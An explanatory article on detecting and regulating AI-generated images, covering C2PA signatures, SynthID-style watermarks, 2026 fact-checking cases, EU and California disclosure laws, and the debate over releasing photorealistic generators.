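Provenance records don't depend on how a picture looks. In the main standard, C2PA, a camera computes a hash, a short string that changes if any part of the image data changes. It signs the hash with a secret key stored in the device and saves the signature with details such as the time. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature with the camera's public certificate. If a newspaper crops the picture, its software can add a second signed record of the change.

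The record is usually stored as extra data in the file, so a screenshot does not include it, and many apps delete it when they re-save a picture. Most genuine photographs never had a record, so a missing one is not evidence of a fake. A valid signature shows only that a particular camera recorded a particular pattern of light, and a camera will also sign a photograph of a generated image displayed on a screen.

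If signed photographs had been common in April 2026, the Daejeon searchers could have asked for the original file before they moved. Because such photographs were not common, a missing signature would not have helped the searchers judge whether the image was real.

### Watermarks hidden in the pixels

A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture itself. In a simple version, the generator has a secret pattern with a value $w_i$ of +1 or −1 for each of the picture's $n$ pixels, chosen at random. It brightens or darkens each pixel by a small amount $a$ to match. To look for the mark, a program multiplies each pixel's brightness (minus the picture's average) by its pattern value and adds up the results. In an unmarked picture the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. In a marked one, all the small changes add up, and the total stands out by

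$$\frac{a\,n}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}=\frac{a\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

standard deviations, where $\sigma$ is the ordinary variation in brightness. With a million pixels, a variation of 50 brightness levels and a change of just one level, the total is 20 standard deviations above chance, although no viewer would see a difference. Someone who crops away three quarters of the picture lowers this only to 10, provided the program can still line up the pattern.

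Tilting or resizing the picture breaks that alignment. Practical systems such as Google's SynthID therefore train two networks, one to embed the mark and one to find it, to cope with common changes.

The SynthID watermark helped expose several fakes in 2026. *AI, outdated visuals fuel misinformation after Maduro's capture*, an AFP report in The Standard, describes how Google's Gemini detected the watermark in the picture of Maduro in custody. Full Fact reports that the forensics specialist Hany Farid found it too. Blurred and tilted versions were also circulating, and PolitiFact looked for uncropped copies to test. When a fake photo of the German chancellor Friedrich Merz with Jeffrey Epstein spread in September, Lead Stories found the watermark in the earliest versions.

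A watermark doesn't help if nobody checks for it before publishing. In March 2026, several Taiwanese outlets ran an AI image of Maduro in a prison cell, two months after Colombian fact-checkers had debunked it. Annie Lab (2026) could still detect the image's watermark. Major British outlets made a similar mistake with pictures of the August 2025 earthquake in Afghanistan. Full Fact's *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets* reports that Farid called the SynthID watermark in those images "highly compelling" evidence of AI.

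The larger gap is that only some developers add watermarks. A checking tool generally recognises only the marks it was built for, and people who run an open generator on their own computers can often switch the marking off. Realism training doesn't weaken watermarks, since a developer can add one to any picture, but it also gives developers no reason to add them.

### Disclosure duties in the EU and California

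Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide generators to add machine-detectable marks to synthetic images, video, audio and text, as far as this is technically feasible. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to give providers of generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. The Act also requires those who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. It defines a deepfake as content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, a notice that doesn't spoil the work is enough.

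California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) took effect on the same day, after lawmakers postponed it from January. Developers of generators with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer a free tool that detects their own generators' output. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must show users any standard provenance data they find and must not knowingly strip it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer an option to record such data.

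The platform rule addresses one of the main weaknesses of signed records, which is that apps delete them. But neither law would require someone like the man in Daejeon to label a fake. The EU duty to disclose deepfakes exempts personal, non-professional use, and California's duties apply to companies. The EU duty probably doesn't cover a newspaper that republishes a stranger's fake either, because the newspaper hasn't used an AI system to make anything. South Korean police arrested their suspect for obstructing official duties by deception, an offence that doesn't depend on how the picture was made.

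### Whether to release generators trained for photorealism

Photorealistic generators have many honest uses. A film crew can extend a set or plan a stunt, an architect can show a building before anyone pays for it, and engineers can produce training images of events too rare or dangerous to film. Synthetic liver scans have also helped neural networks find real tumours.

People who favour release can also argue that most visual misinformation doesn't need a generator. Of the roughly 66,000 misleading image posts that Chrysidis and colleagues collected from X, 60% used real pictures with false captions and 16% used AI. For video, the shares were 76% and 13%. Withholding one more generator would not prevent false captions. Open release also helps defenders, since Ding and colleagues made many of their test images by running 15 generators themselves.

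These shares probably understate the problem, because they count only flagged posts and so miss any fake that fooled everyone. The volume of AI images has also been rising. AI images were 1.56 times as common among the most viral 1% of image posts as among image posts overall.

Fakes also harm more than the people who believe them. In Daejeon, police officers and firefighters bore the consequences of a stranger's joke. Fakes can make real visual evidence easier to dismiss, too. Misbar reports that Maduro's supporters cited the debunked pictures to dismiss all footage of his capture as fabricated, including verified video of his arrival at court. Fact-checkers can't undo this by exposing more fakes, because each exposure gives a liar another example to cite.

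Honest uses of a generator don't require most of what makes it dangerous. A film audience needs convincing skin and light, but it can't see faint noise and loses nothing if every frame carries a watermark. Training data is a partial exception, because a network trained on marked synthetic images and unmarked real ones might learn to use the mark as a shortcut. For nearly every other use, a developer could train away visible faults, leave in the hidden traces that forensic detectors rely on, and add a robust watermark. Rewarding a generator for fooling those detectors is much harder to defend, because removing the traces mainly benefits people who want to avoid being caught.

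However, a developer's restraint has limited effect once a model's weights are public, because others can train the model further. RealGen, for instance, used detector rewards to train an open generator built by someone else.
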